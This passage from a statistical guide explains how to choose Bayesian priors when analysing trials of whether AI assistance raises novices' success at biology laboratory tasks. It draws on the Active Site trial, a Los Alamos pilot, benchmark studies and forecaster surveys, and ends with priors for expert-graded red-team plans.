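The last analyst would report that AI probably more than halved the novices' odds of success, although four people finished with AI and five without. The confident prior pulls the estimate of the control arm's success rate up to about 14%, as if the low observed rate were mostly bad luck. No such prior raises the estimate for the AI arm, so AI seems to have made people less likely to succeed.

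One remedy is to keep the baseline prior wide. Another is to put the prior on the average of the two arms' log odds, then add half the effect for the AI arm and subtract half for the control arm. Irons and Cinelli describe this second option as the usual form of the log odds approach. With the same overconfident prior on the average, the estimated odds ratio would be about 0.95, because the prior's error raises the estimates for both arms together.

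Even this form can mislead when success is rare. Its common default gives the average log odds a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which centres both rates on 50%. Irons and Cinelli tried it on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial, where 9 of 19,965 vaccinated people and 169 of 20,172 people given a placebo caught COVID-19. The default gave an efficacy of 91%, while the other priors they tried gave 94%. They attribute the difference to the pull towards 50%. That trial had 178 cases, and a badly placed default could distort the estimate far more in a trial with only nine successes.

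### Setting the effect

A reasonable starting prior for the effect is a normal distribution on the log odds ratio with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between about 0.14 and 7.1. Under this prior, AI assistance is as likely to hinder as to help, and odds ratios in the hundreds have almost no probability. The prior still allows for every effect that anyone seriously predicted for the Active Site trial.

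A standard deviation of 0.5, which the first worked example used for illustration, is harder to defend here. The specialists' forecasts amount to an odds ratio of about 2.7, and an effect at least that large has only a 2% chance under this prior, compared with 16% under a prior with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst who wants the narrower prior needs evidence from outside the trial that the specialists were wrong to expect so much.

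### Simulating trials from the prior

Analysts can check their priors by simulating trials from them, which is called *prior predictive simulation*. Most people who know the task can judge whether a simulated trial is believable, but a standard deviation on the log odds scale is hard to judge directly. The computer draws a baseline and an effect from the priors, converts them into a success rate for each arm, and draws the number of successes. For example, it might draw a log odds of −1.4 for the control arm and an effect of 0.5, which give success rates of 20% and 29%. The simulated trial might then have 15 successes among 76 people without AI and 22 among 77 with it. The analyst repeats this several thousand times and looks at the spread of results.

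The table compares three sets of priors for the core workflow.

| | Standard deviation of 10 for the control arm's log odds and the effect | Separate uniform prior for each arm | Baseline centred on 12%, standard deviation 1 for baseline and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% range for the control arm's true rate | 0% to 100% | 2.5% to 97.5% | 2% to 49% |
| Chance that the whole control arm fails or the whole arm succeeds | 63% | 3% | 2% |
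| 95% range for the odds ratio | 1 in 300 million to 300 million | 1/167 to 167 | 0.14 to 7.1 |
| Chance that the true rates differ by more than 50 points | 24% | 25% | 0.6% |

With the widest priors, most simulated trials have a control arm in which all 76 people get the same result, which nobody planning an eight-week trial expects. The uniform priors pass this check but fail the previous one, because they imply a one-in-four chance that AI would shift the completion rate by more than 50 points, and no one thought that chance was so high. The third set of priors produces believable trials.

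When revising a prior, the analyst should compare the simulations with what people knew before the trial. Adjusting the priors until the simulated trials resemble the actual one would use the same data twice and make the posterior too narrow. It is safest to run the simulations and finalize the priors before anyone sees the trial results.

### Priors on benefit and harm

Irons and Cinelli think that log odds ratios are too hard to reason about, and propose setting priors on three probabilities instead. They call the method BREASE, for baseline risk, efficacy and adverse side effects. In terms of uplift, the three are:

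- the baseline rate, *p*
- the *benefit*, *b*: the probability that someone who would fail without AI succeeds with it
- the *harm*, *h*: the probability that someone who would succeed without AI fails with it

The success rate with AI is then (1 − *h*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*). If 6.6% of novices would succeed unaided, AI rescues 5% of those who would fail, and it misleads 20% of those who would succeed, the rate with AI is about 10%. (Irons and Cinelli code the outcome as something bad, such as death. An analyst who uses their formulas with success as the outcome has to swap the two labels: their "side effects" become the benefit and their "efficacy" becomes the harm.)

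Each probability gets its own beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The analyst chooses its mean and a "prior sample size", which sets how much data the prior counts as. A biosecurity specialist can more easily estimate how many failing novices would succeed with a chatbot than give the standard deviation of a log odds ratio. The method also links the arms, because it calculates the rate with AI from the baseline. If the expected benefit and harm add up to less than 1, a higher baseline implies a higher rate with AI.

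The benefit and harm cannot be estimated separately from the data, because nobody in the trial made a first attempt both with and without AI. For cell culture, the observed success rates are consistent with AI rescuing 30% of the people who would have failed and harming no one. They are equally consistent with AI rescuing all of them and causing 56% of the people who would have succeeded to fail. The priors on benefit and harm are therefore best seen as a way to build a sensible prior for the success rates with and without AI, which can be estimated from the data.

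For analysts who have no specific beliefs, Irons and Cinelli suggest a uniform prior on the baseline success rate and a mean of 0.3 for both benefit and harm. Under these defaults, the expected success rate is the same in both arms, but only because the average baseline is 50%. If an analyst lowers the baseline to a more realistic 12% and leaves the other settings alone, the expected rate with AI becomes 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 88%, or about 35%, nearly triple the baseline. With a mean harm of 0.3, the mean benefit would have to be about 0.04 for the prior to imply no average effect. This mistake is easy to make in uplift trials, where success is usually rare, but an analyst can catch it with a simulation.

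Irons and Cinelli tested their prior on an aspirin trial in which 10 of 11,037 people on aspirin and 26 of 11,034 on placebo died of a heart attack. With its default settings, their prior gives a risk ratio of 0.44, compared with 0.40 from separate uniform priors and 0.48 from the log odds approach. All three 95% credible intervals exclude 1, but the interval from their prior includes 1 if the analyst lowers the expected benefit and harm to 0.2 or less. The prior can therefore change the conclusion even in a trial with more than 22,000 participants when only 36 of them have the outcome.

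They also compared the default priors on 39 trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The BREASE default predicted the results better than separate uniform priors in every trial, and better than the log odds default in more than 74% of them. But all 39 trials had reported no effect, which favours a prior that concentrates on small differences. The comparison is therefore good evidence against separate uniform priors, but weaker evidence for choosing BREASE over log odds. For uplift trials, either BREASE or log odds will do if the simulations are believable. Log odds are more practical when there are several tasks, because standard software can pool them.

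### Partial pooling

*Partial pooling*, also called hierarchical modelling, assumes that the effects of AI on the five Active Site tasks vary around a common average, and it estimates the average and the amount of variation together. It is a compromise between estimating each task's effect separately and combining all the results as if the effect were the same on every task. With separate estimates, the one for RNA quantification would be based on 13 successes, while combining all the results would hide any real differences between tasks. *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the same approach to evaluate language models.

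Two of Irons and Cinelli's analyses show how much pooling can change an estimate. In the vaccine trial, the results for people aged 75 and over were too sparse to be useful alone, giving an efficacy interval of −11% to 99%. Partial pooling across age groups narrowed this to 45% to 97%. The added precision comes from assuming that the vaccine works similarly at different ages. The other analysis combined 13 trials of aspirin for preventing heart attacks. Assuming an identical effect in every trial gave a risk ratio of 0.90, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.97. Allowing the effect to vary left the ratio at 0.90 but widened the interval to 0.78 to 1.13, which no longer excluded 1.

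For uplift, let the effect on each task, as a log odds ratio, come from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ*. Here *μ* is the average effect across tasks and *τ* is the *between-task standard deviation*. If a task's own estimate has standard error *e*, its pooled estimate is a weighted average:

pooled estimate = [*τ*²/(*τ*² + *e*²)] × task's own estimate + [*e*²/(*τ*² + *e*²)] × estimated average

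When *τ* is small, the tasks are nearly alike and each task's estimate moves most of the way to the average, but it moves only a little when *τ* is large.

People also differ in skill. Someone with steady hands and patience is likely to do well at several tasks, so 153 people attempting five tasks do not provide 765 independent pieces of evidence. A *participant-level* model gives each person a skill that affects all their tasks, and estimates the standard deviation of skill across people. The effect prior then applies to the odds ratio for the same person with and without AI. If skill has a standard deviation of 2 on the log odds scale, an odds ratio of 2 for each person gives an odds ratio of only about 1.6 between the groups. An analyst should therefore run the simulations on the full model and check the group success rates.

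### Why the between-task prior matters with five tasks

Five noisy results provide little information about how much effects vary. The next table shows a simplified version of the pooled analysis, using the log odds ratios and standard errors of the five Active Site tasks. This version treats the tasks as independent and gives the average effect a normal prior of scale 1. Each row fixes *τ* at a different value.

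| Between-task standard deviation, *τ* | 95% of tasks have odds ratios within this factor of the typical one | Estimated odds ratio for cloning | 95% interval for a new task | Probability of the data, relative to *τ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 0.96 to 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.20 | 0.72 to 2.6 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.01 | 0.44 to 4.2 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 0.88 | 0.15 to 11 | 0.07 |

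Molecular cloning is the task where the AI arm did slightly worse, with an observed odds ratio of 0.82. Depending on *τ*, the pooled estimate for cloning can indicate that AI probably helped, made no difference, or hindered the work. The upper end of the interval for a new task also depends on *τ*, ranging from 2 to 11. The results make a *τ* of 1 improbable, but they hardly distinguish 0 from 0.25, and favour 0 over 0.5 by less than three to one. Data from 50 tasks would largely determine *τ*, but with only five, the estimates depend heavily on its prior.

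In practice, the analyst gives *τ* a prior and averages over its possible values. A half-normal prior is common because *τ* is a standard deviation and can't be negative.

| Scale of the half-normal prior on *τ* | 95% interval for a new task's odds ratio | Chance that the odds ratio exceeds 2.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.76 to 2.4 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 to 3.0 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 0.51 to 3.5 | 5.7% |

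The prior on the average effect matters much less than the between-task prior. At a *τ* of 0.25, it gets about 5% of the weight in estimating the average, and the five tasks get the rest. So an analyst who carefully justifies the effect prior but leaves the between-task prior at a software default has focused on the wrong prior.

An analyst can choose the scale by considering how much the effects on two tasks could plausibly differ. With a scale of 0.5, the median *τ* is about 0.34, and at that value nearly all tasks have odds ratios within a factor of two of the typical one. That much variation seems reasonable for five laboratory techniques with the same participants and AI models. An analyst can also look at how much effects varied in other fields, as *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* does with collections of published meta-analyses.

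### The Active Site model

Hong and colleagues fitted four models to the five tasks. Two were task-level models, which ignored differences in skill between people, and two were participant-level models. At each level, one model estimated the tasks independently and the other used partial pooling. They chose among the models by *cross-validation*, which scores each model on how well it predicts results held out from the fitting. Scores closer to zero are better.

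| Model | Partial pooling across tasks | Individual skill | Cross-validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-level, independent | No | No | −364.9 |
| Task-level, hierarchical | Yes | No | −362.7 |
| Participant-level, independent | No | Yes | −310.8 |
| Participant-level, hierarchical | Yes | Yes | −309.0 |

The score is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gave to the left-out results. On average across the 765 results (153 people and five tasks), the best model gave the actual result a probability of about 67%, compared with 62% for the task-level models, so allowing for individual skill clearly improved the predictions.

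The case for partial pooling is much weaker. It improved the participant-level score by only 1.8, and Hong and colleagues do not report a standard error for that difference. The scores themselves have standard errors of about 16, but these cannot be used to judge the difference, because results that are hard for one model to predict are usually hard for the other. The size of the scores also suggests that the test left out one person's result on one task at a time. If so, it measured how well the models predict results for people and tasks already in the data, and gives little information about predictions for a new task.

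Hong and colleagues used the chosen model to estimate a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability that AI helped. The 1.42 given earlier (0.74 to 2.62) is the same model's estimate for a new task and new participants. The core-task estimate is above 1, unlike the raw risk ratio of 0.79, because the model uses data from all the individual tasks, four of which favoured the AI arm.

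These figures are for task completion. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, describes the 1.4-fold figure as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement", but that was a separate outcome, which Hong and colleagues analysed with a different model.

Hong and colleagues describe their priors as "weakly informative" and say that they "softly constrain parameters to a reasonable range", but they give no numbers in the methods section or in the appendix table that compares the four models. They say that their analysis code is public, so a reviewer should look there for the priors on the baselines, the average effect, the variation in skill and the variation between tasks. The prior on variation between tasks matters most for the new-task estimate. The published interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is similar to those from the simplified analysis with a scale of 0.25 or 0.5, but it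 is a risk ratio from a more complex model, so a reviewer can't infer from the similarity which prior they used.

They also report that the four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks. They report no similar comparison of different priors.

### Whether the trial rules out effects above 2.6-fold

Hong and colleagues write that the upper end of the interval for a new task is "likely ruling out" effects greater than 2.62-fold. Within their model, the chance of a larger effect is 2.5%. Without pooling, the trial would not support this limit. The ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the risk ratio extend to 3.3 for virus production and 4.4 for RNA quantification. (The one for the core workflow happens to end at 2.62 as well, but that is a coincidence.)

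The limit is fairly robust to changes in the between-task prior. In the simplified analysis, the chance of an odds ratio above 2.62 stays between about 2% and 6%. The risk ratio is close to the odds ratio when success is rare and smaller when success is common, so it is no more likely to exceed 2.62. An analyst who accepts the model's other assumptions can reasonably call a larger effect unlikely.

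One of those assumptions, that the tasks give separate evidence about AI's effect, doesn't hold, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Fifty-three people in the AI arm and 42 in the control arm succeeded at cell culture. Of these, 26% in the AI arm and 21% in the control arm went on to produce the virus, a ratio of 1.23, compared with 1.54 among all participants. Part of the apparent uplift in virus production is therefore the AI arm's cell-culture advantage counted again. The 1.23 isn't a fair estimate of AI's effect on virus production either, because the people who succeeded at cell culture are no longer randomly assigned groups. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly isolate AI's effect on each task, because some tasks had to be completed before others and participants could choose which to attempt.

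The model also assumes that nobody could say in advance whether a new task's effect would be larger or smaller than those of the five old tasks. This may be roughly true for another bench technique, but the participants' conversations suggest why the effects differed between tasks. The AI models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got the DNA sequences and reagents for cloning wrong. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. If a task depends mainly on planning or finding information, there is no strong reason to expect its effect to come from the same distribution, and a narrower interval for *τ* would not help. The same applies to the effects of newer AI models, which the trial did not test.

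A limit for one task also does not apply to a sequence of tasks. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three tasks, and success at one did not depend on the others, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9. In the trial, only nine people completed the core workflow, too few to show whether gains multiply in this way.

Finally, the researchers planned this analysis after finding that few people had completed the tasks. Results on most tasks leaned towards AI, so pooling them at that stage is less trustworthy than planning to do so in advance, even if the researchers had good reasons. The four models agree, which reduces the concern about model choice but not about the unreported priors. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, adds that no one yet knows whether such trials overestimate or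 underestimate AI's effects outside the laboratory. The trial therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about ruling out effects, namely that with mid-2025 models, AI probably did not multiply novices' success at a single laboratory task of this kind by more than about 2.6.

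## Building a prior from earlier trials, benchmarks and forecasts

The weak prior used so far for the core workflow (mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the log odds ratio) reflects almost nothing that people knew about AI and novices before the trial. An *informative prior* takes its centre and width from outside evidence, such as an earlier trial or a survey of forecasters. With only nine completions, the choice of prior can change the conclusion. A prior based on the forecasts raises the estimated odds ratio from 0.84 to about 1.8.

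### When outside evidence belongs in a prior

Outside evidence is worth using when a decision depends on the best overall estimate and the trial is too small to provide one. The weak prior is better for a reader who wants to know what the trial's own data show.

An analyst should choose the evidence for any prior before seeing the trial's results. Both studies discussed below appeared after the Active Site trial had finished. Their data are independent of the trial's data, but an analyst who already knows the trial's counts of four and five completions could pick whichever study gives the answer they prefer.

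Sources can also overlap. Forecasters read benchmark results, so an analyst who multiplies a prior built from benchmarks by one built from forecasts counts some of the evidence twice and gets a prior that is too narrow.

The evidence usually concerns a somewhat different effect, measured with other tasks, other participants or an older model, so the analyst has to discount it.

### Three ways to discount

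Suppose an earlier study estimated a log odds ratio *d*₀ with standard error *e*₀. Taken at face value, this estimate gives a normal prior with mean *d*₀ and standard deviation *e*₀.

The simplest discount is a wider variance. The analyst judges how far the true effect in the new trial might lie from the true effect in the old study, expresses that as a standard deviation *σ*, and sets:

prior standard deviation = √(*e*₀² + *σ*²)

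This is closely related to partial pooling. If both effects vary around a common average with standard deviation *τ*, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × *τ*. But *τ* cannot be estimated from a single earlier study, so the analyst has to supply it.

A *power prior* raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *a* between 0 and 1 and combines it with a weak initial prior. For an effect size *θ*:

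prior(*θ*) ∝ initial prior(*θ*) × [likelihood of the old data at *θ*]^*a*

In the normal approximation, the old study's standard error becomes *e*₀/√*a*. Setting *a* to 0 ignores the study, setting it to 1 pools it fully with the new trial, and setting it to 0.1 treats it as if it had found the same result with a tenth of the participants. An advantage of this method is that reviewers find it easy to picture.

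A *mixture prior* combines an informative prior with a weak one:

prior(*θ*) = *w* × Normal(*m*₁, *s*₁²) + (1 − *w*) × Normal(*m*₂, *s*₂²)

Here *w* is the probability, judged beforehand, that the outside evidence applies to the new trial. Once the trial reports an estimate *d* with standard error *e*, the weight becomes:

*w*′ = *w f*₁ / [*w f*₁ + (1 − *w*) *f*₂]

where *f*₁ is the density of *d* under a normal distribution with mean *m*₁ and variance *s*₁² + *e*², and *f*₂ is the same for the weak component. The posterior mixes the two ordinary posteriors in the proportions *w*′ and 1 − *w*′. If the trial conflicts with the outside evidence, *w*′ falls and the estimate moves towards the one from the weak prior. The other two methods fix the discount in advance.

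All three methods reduce how much the outside evidence counts, but none corrects a biased centre. If there is reason to think the old study overstates the effect, the analyst also has to move the centre.

### A computer-based study

The largest published effect on novices comes from tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and coding problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI models as for those with the internet only (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

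The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.5.

The study also had only 57 participants across its eight task sets. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds worked through the six sets of written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order. The other 47, who had programming experience, did the two longer sets, usually one task each.

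On the log odds scale, the result is about 1.43 with a standard error of 0.24. If the analyst used it at face value as a prior for the core workflow, it would get 89% of the weight and produce an odds ratio of 3.5, with a credible interval from 2.2 to 5.4. The analyst would then report a large, well-established benefit from a trial in which the AI arm did slightly worse. A power prior with *a* = 0.1, combined with the weak prior, gives an odds ratio of 1.5 (0.60 to 3.6).

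Even that discount is hard to defend here, because its effect would shrink as the study grew. With a hundred times as many participants, a power of 0.1 would leave a standard deviation of only 0.08, but adding people who answer questions on a screen would not show how much AI helps someone keep cells alive. Adding variance describes the problem better, because the prior's standard deviation can then never fall below *σ*. For the present study, a *σ* of 1 is equivalent to a power of about 0.06.

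The prior for the next laboratory trial should also be centred below 1.43, the computer-based log odds ratio. If the five Active Site tasks share one effect, their pooled odds ratio is about 1.4, a third of the computer-based odds ratio. Weaker AI probably doesn't explain the smaller effect in the laboratory, because Zhang and colleagues' participants used models of the same generation as the Active Site participants, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The comparison between the trials is loose, because the people and tasks also differed, and it can't inform a prior for the Active Site trial itself, because it relies on that trial's results.

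One of the eight task sets, a long virology design problem, showed no benefit from AI. People without AI scored 0.58 and people with it scored 0.53. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the key published paper, so there was little left to find. If they are right, part of the uplift on other tasks came from AI helping people find information, and that part should shrink where novices can find the right document themselves.

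### The Los Alamos pilot

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory is a closer match because it took place in a real laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and gave five of them, chosen at random, OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. The task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, which takes about three days.

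On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without, an odds ratio of 6 (approximate 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 102). After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without, an odds ratio of 2.25.

This result barely needs discounting, because its standard error of 1.44 already gives it less weight than the weak prior. Adding it at full weight moves the core-workflow odds ratio from 0.84 to 1.10 if the analyst uses the first attempts, or to 0.99 using the confirmed protein. Only the choice of outcome separates these two estimates, so that choice needs a justification. The normal approximation is also very rough with ten people.

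There are other reasons for caution. An expert helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against treating the completion rates as ground truth. The task was also far shorter than the Active Site workflow.

They think studies like theirs should aim to describe how AI changes people's work rather than to reach statistical significance. In early sessions, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Such observations can't set the centre of a prior, but they help an analyst judge which tasks the result should apply to.

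### Why benchmark scores do not convert into uplift

To convert a model's benchmark score into uplift, an analyst would need to know how much of the model's ability reaches the user and how well the user would have done without the model.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices using models can score well below models working alone. On one set of molecular biology questions, the novices scored 0.25 and the models scored 0.49. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 0.28, while the best model alone scored 0.21. No fixed rate for converting model scores into uplift would fit both results.

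In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer, whereas experts write most benchmark questions and use technical language.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation that builds such benchmarks, lists further problems in its essay *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. Standard test runs often fail to draw out everything a model can do, and leaked answers can inflate its score. A model's usefulness may also jump once it passes some level that nobody can identify in advance. SecureBio concludes that the link between scores and potential harm is "poorly understood".

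An analyst could estimate how novices' uplift varies with models' scores by using trials in which researchers recorded both. SecureBio counts only the Active Site trial as large enough so far, and one data point is not enough to estimate that relationship.

Benchmarks can still inform a prior in a more limited way. If a model clearly lacks the knowledge a task requires, and the testers made a serious effort to elicit it, the analyst can lower the probability of large effects. SecureBio supports this use but stresses that wrongly ruling out a risk is far worse than wrongly suspecting one, so the prior's upper tail should shrink only a little. Benchmarks can also show that one model is stronger than another, which matters when the analyst uses an old trial to set a prior for a new model.

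### What the forecasters expected

Forecasts avoid the conversion problem because researchers can ask people to predict the outcome the trial measures. The 12% and 27% used earlier come from such a survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran before the Active Site results were available. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

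| | Core workflow without AI | Core workflow with AI | Odds ratio | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.7 | 1.00 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.2 | 0.78 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.6 | 0.44 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.78 | −0.25 |

(The odds ratios follow by arithmetic from the percentages.)

Parry and colleagues rank the superforecasters as the most accurate group and the virologists as the least, which is right for the success rates. But the virologists came closer on the odds ratio, which is the quantity that matters for an effect prior. They greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but expected AI to make less difference. A good record at predicting success rates therefore doesn't guarantee a good prior for the effect, though the groups are too small and the differences between them too noisy to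 justify preferring virologists.

Each odds ratio in the table is calculated from two medians, so it is not the median of the forecasters' own odds ratios. This is why the figure for all 77 forecasters can exceed the figures for both groups shown. An analyst with the individual answers should calculate each forecaster's log odds ratio and then take the median.

### How much to trust forecasts

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results to compare. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect, so discarding forecasts altogether would waste information.

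Expertise in the field did not make forecasters more accurate, and people who were more confident tended to be less accurate. Experts' confidence is therefore not a reason to narrow a prior. The Social Science Prediction Platform, the website that collected the forecasts, recommends averaging several people's forecasts, shrinking them towards realistic benchmarks, and giving more weight to people with good records.

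The way researchers ask for forecasts also affects the answers. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, randomly varied the format of their questions and found that people gave higher forecasts when they answered on a slider with a wider range.

The average overestimate in these social science projects may not match the one for AI in a laboratory, so how far to shrink is a judgement. Halving the log odds ratio is a reasonable starting point, provided the prior is wide enough to allow for no shrinkage or much more shrinkage than this. Agreement among the forecasters is a poor guide to how wide to make it, because most of the 77 were wrong in the same direction.

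### The core workflow with a forecast-based prior

Suppose an analyst takes the median forecasts at face value and uses a normal prior with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5. Its precision is 4, compared with 2.1 for the trial, so:

posterior mean = (4 × 1.0 + 2.1 × (−0.25)) / (4 + 2.1) ≈ 0.57

posterior standard deviation = 1 / √(4 + 2.1) ≈ 0.41

That is an odds ratio of about 1.8, with a credible interval from 0.8 to 3.9. The table compares it with more cautious ways of using the same forecasts.

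| Prior on the log odds ratio | Estimated odds ratio | 95% credible interval | Probability that AI helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.84 | 0.28 to 2.6 | 38% |
| Forecasts at face value: mean 1.0, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.80 to 3.9 | 92% |
| Forecasts, widened: mean 1.0, standard deviation 1 | 1.2 | 0.38 to 3.6 | 61% |
| Forecasts, halved and widened: mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 to 3.0 | 49% |
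| Equal mixture of the first two rows | 1.1 | 0.31 to 3.3 | 56% |

The 92% comes almost entirely from the prior, under which AI had only a 2% chance of failing to help. Nothing in the survey justifies a standard deviation as small as 0.5. Doubling the standard deviation without moving the centre removes most of the apparent benefit.

With the mixture prior, the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance whether the forecasters are right, because the trial's result changes the weight on their forecasts. The density of the trial's estimate is 0.16 under the forecast component and 0.32 under the weak one, so the weight on the forecasts falls from 50% to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.32), or about 33%. If the trial had matched the success rates in the researchers' planning simulation, with about 31 completions against 14, the weight would have risen to 74%.

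But a trial with nine successes is only weak evidence against the forecasts. Its estimate is 1.25 below the forecast mean, and the standard deviation of that difference, allowing for the uncertainty in both, is √(0.5² + 0.69²) ≈ 0.85. The result is only about 1.5 standard deviations from the forecast mean, so a third of the weight stays on the forecasts, even though Parry and colleagues describe the forecasters as badly surprised. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, that weight would drop to 12%. A mixture protects least against a bad forecast in small trials, where the prior has the most influence on the estimate.

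The weak component also needs a sensible width. Widening it to a standard deviation of 5 to make the fallback more neutral would raise the weight on the forecasts to 67% and the estimated odds ratio to 1.5. This is the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox again, since *f*₁/*f*₂ is a Bayes factor between the two components. The fallback should be a prior that the analyst would be willing to use alone.

For the Active Site trial, the halved and widened forecasts and the mixture are both defensible priors, and they give similar results. Using the forecasts without adjustment is not defensible.

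### When the new trial tests a stronger model

A trial of older models can still inform the prior for the next trial if the analyst adds a *shift*, the expected change in the log odds ratio caused by the newer model, and includes the uncertainty about that shift:

new prior mean = old posterior mean + expected shift

new prior standard deviation = √(old posterior standard deviation² + standard deviation of the shift²)

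Widening the prior without shifting it treats the newer model as equally likely to help less or more than the older one. This is strange if the newer model is better at the relevant work, unless something else has changed, such as safeguards that were off in the old trial but are on in the new one.

One source for the shift is another survey. After learning the Active Site results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI arm would complete the core workflow in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Those figures are 0.32 and 0.81 higher in log odds than the observed 5.2%. If the control arm's rate stayed the same, the log odds ratio would rise by the same amounts. Half the forecasters gave a 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, which looks far too confident. Parry and colleagues note that AI benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected. So forecasters tend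 to overestimate what an intervention does for people and underestimate how quickly models improve, and an analyst can't assume that the two errors cancel.

A second source is the record of what went wrong in the old trial. SecureBio proposes matching participants' failures to benchmark tasks that test the same step, then checking whether newer models pass those tasks. It calls such benchmarks "correlates of uplift", after the blood measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection. METR has a compatible plan to run trials perhaps twice a year and use benchmarks to assess the models released in between.

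In molecular cloning, for example, 65 of the 77 people in the AI arm failed. Suppose that reviewers traced a third of those failures to mistakes by the model, that a newer model no longer makes those mistakes, and that half of the people affected would then have succeeded. Successes would rise from 12 to about 23, a shift of about 0.8 in log-odds. Both fractions are invented, but the calculation makes the assumptions explicit. The last assumption is the hardest to check, because someone rescued from one mistake may fail at the next step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make the consequential mistakes they identified, which supports the second assumption but not the other two.

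This example uses an expected shift of 0.6, roughly midway between the forecasters' 0.32 and the invented 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The weak-prior posterior for the core workflow has a mean of −0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.57. Adding the shift gives a prior for the new trial with a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.83, which is an odds ratio of 1.5 with a 95% range from 0.30 to 7.8. The upper limit from an old trial goes out of date faster than the rest of its result. Here, the probability that AI multiplies the odds by at least 2.7, as the forecasters originally expected, rises from 2% for the old models to about 25% for the new one.

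The control arm's result stays useful longer, because a new model does not directly change what novices can do without it. METR considers this baseline one of the trial's most useful results, since experts had disagreed widely about it. Five completions out of 76 give log odds of −2.65 with a standard error of 0.46. Adding a standard deviation of 0.5 for differences in recruitment and laboratory conditions produces a baseline prior that runs from about 2% to 21%, much narrower than the 2% to 49% based on forecasts alone. The main risk to this baseline is that control participants use AI. Only four of the 76 in the Active Site trial reported doing so, but SecureBio warns that it is getting harder to keep control groups from using AI as companies build it into ordinary software.

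## Small red-team exercises and graded plans

Researchers can ask people to write a plan, with or without an AI model, and have experts grade it, which is cheaper than running a laboratory trial. Nobody carries out the plan, so researchers can study tasks that would be too dangerous to attempt. But a grade depends on who marked the plan as well as on who wrote it, so an analyst needs priors for how much graders and writers vary, in addition to priors for the baseline and the effect of the AI model.

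### Priors for scores, graders and teams

Suppose several experts grade each plan from 0 to 10. A simple model of one grade is:

grade = average without AI + effect of AI (if the team had it) + team + grader + remainder

The *team* term is how much better or worse this team's plan is than a typical one. If people work alone, each person counts as a team. The *grader* term is how lenient the expert is, and the *remainder* is whatever one expert sees in a plan that the other experts don't. Each term varies around zero with its own standard deviation (SD), which needs a prior.

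| Quantity | Starting prior on a 0 to 10 scale | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade without AI | Normal, mean 4, SD 2 | Almost any average from 0 to 8 |
| Effect of AI | Normal, mean 0, SD 1.5 | 95% of effects within 3 points of zero; a 25% chance of gaining a point or more |
| SD between teams | Half-normal, scale 2 | Median 1.3, rarely above 4 |
| SD of grader leniency | Half-normal, scale 1 | Median 0.7, rarely above 2 |
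| SD of the remainder | Half-normal, scale 1.5 | Median 1.0, rarely above 3 |

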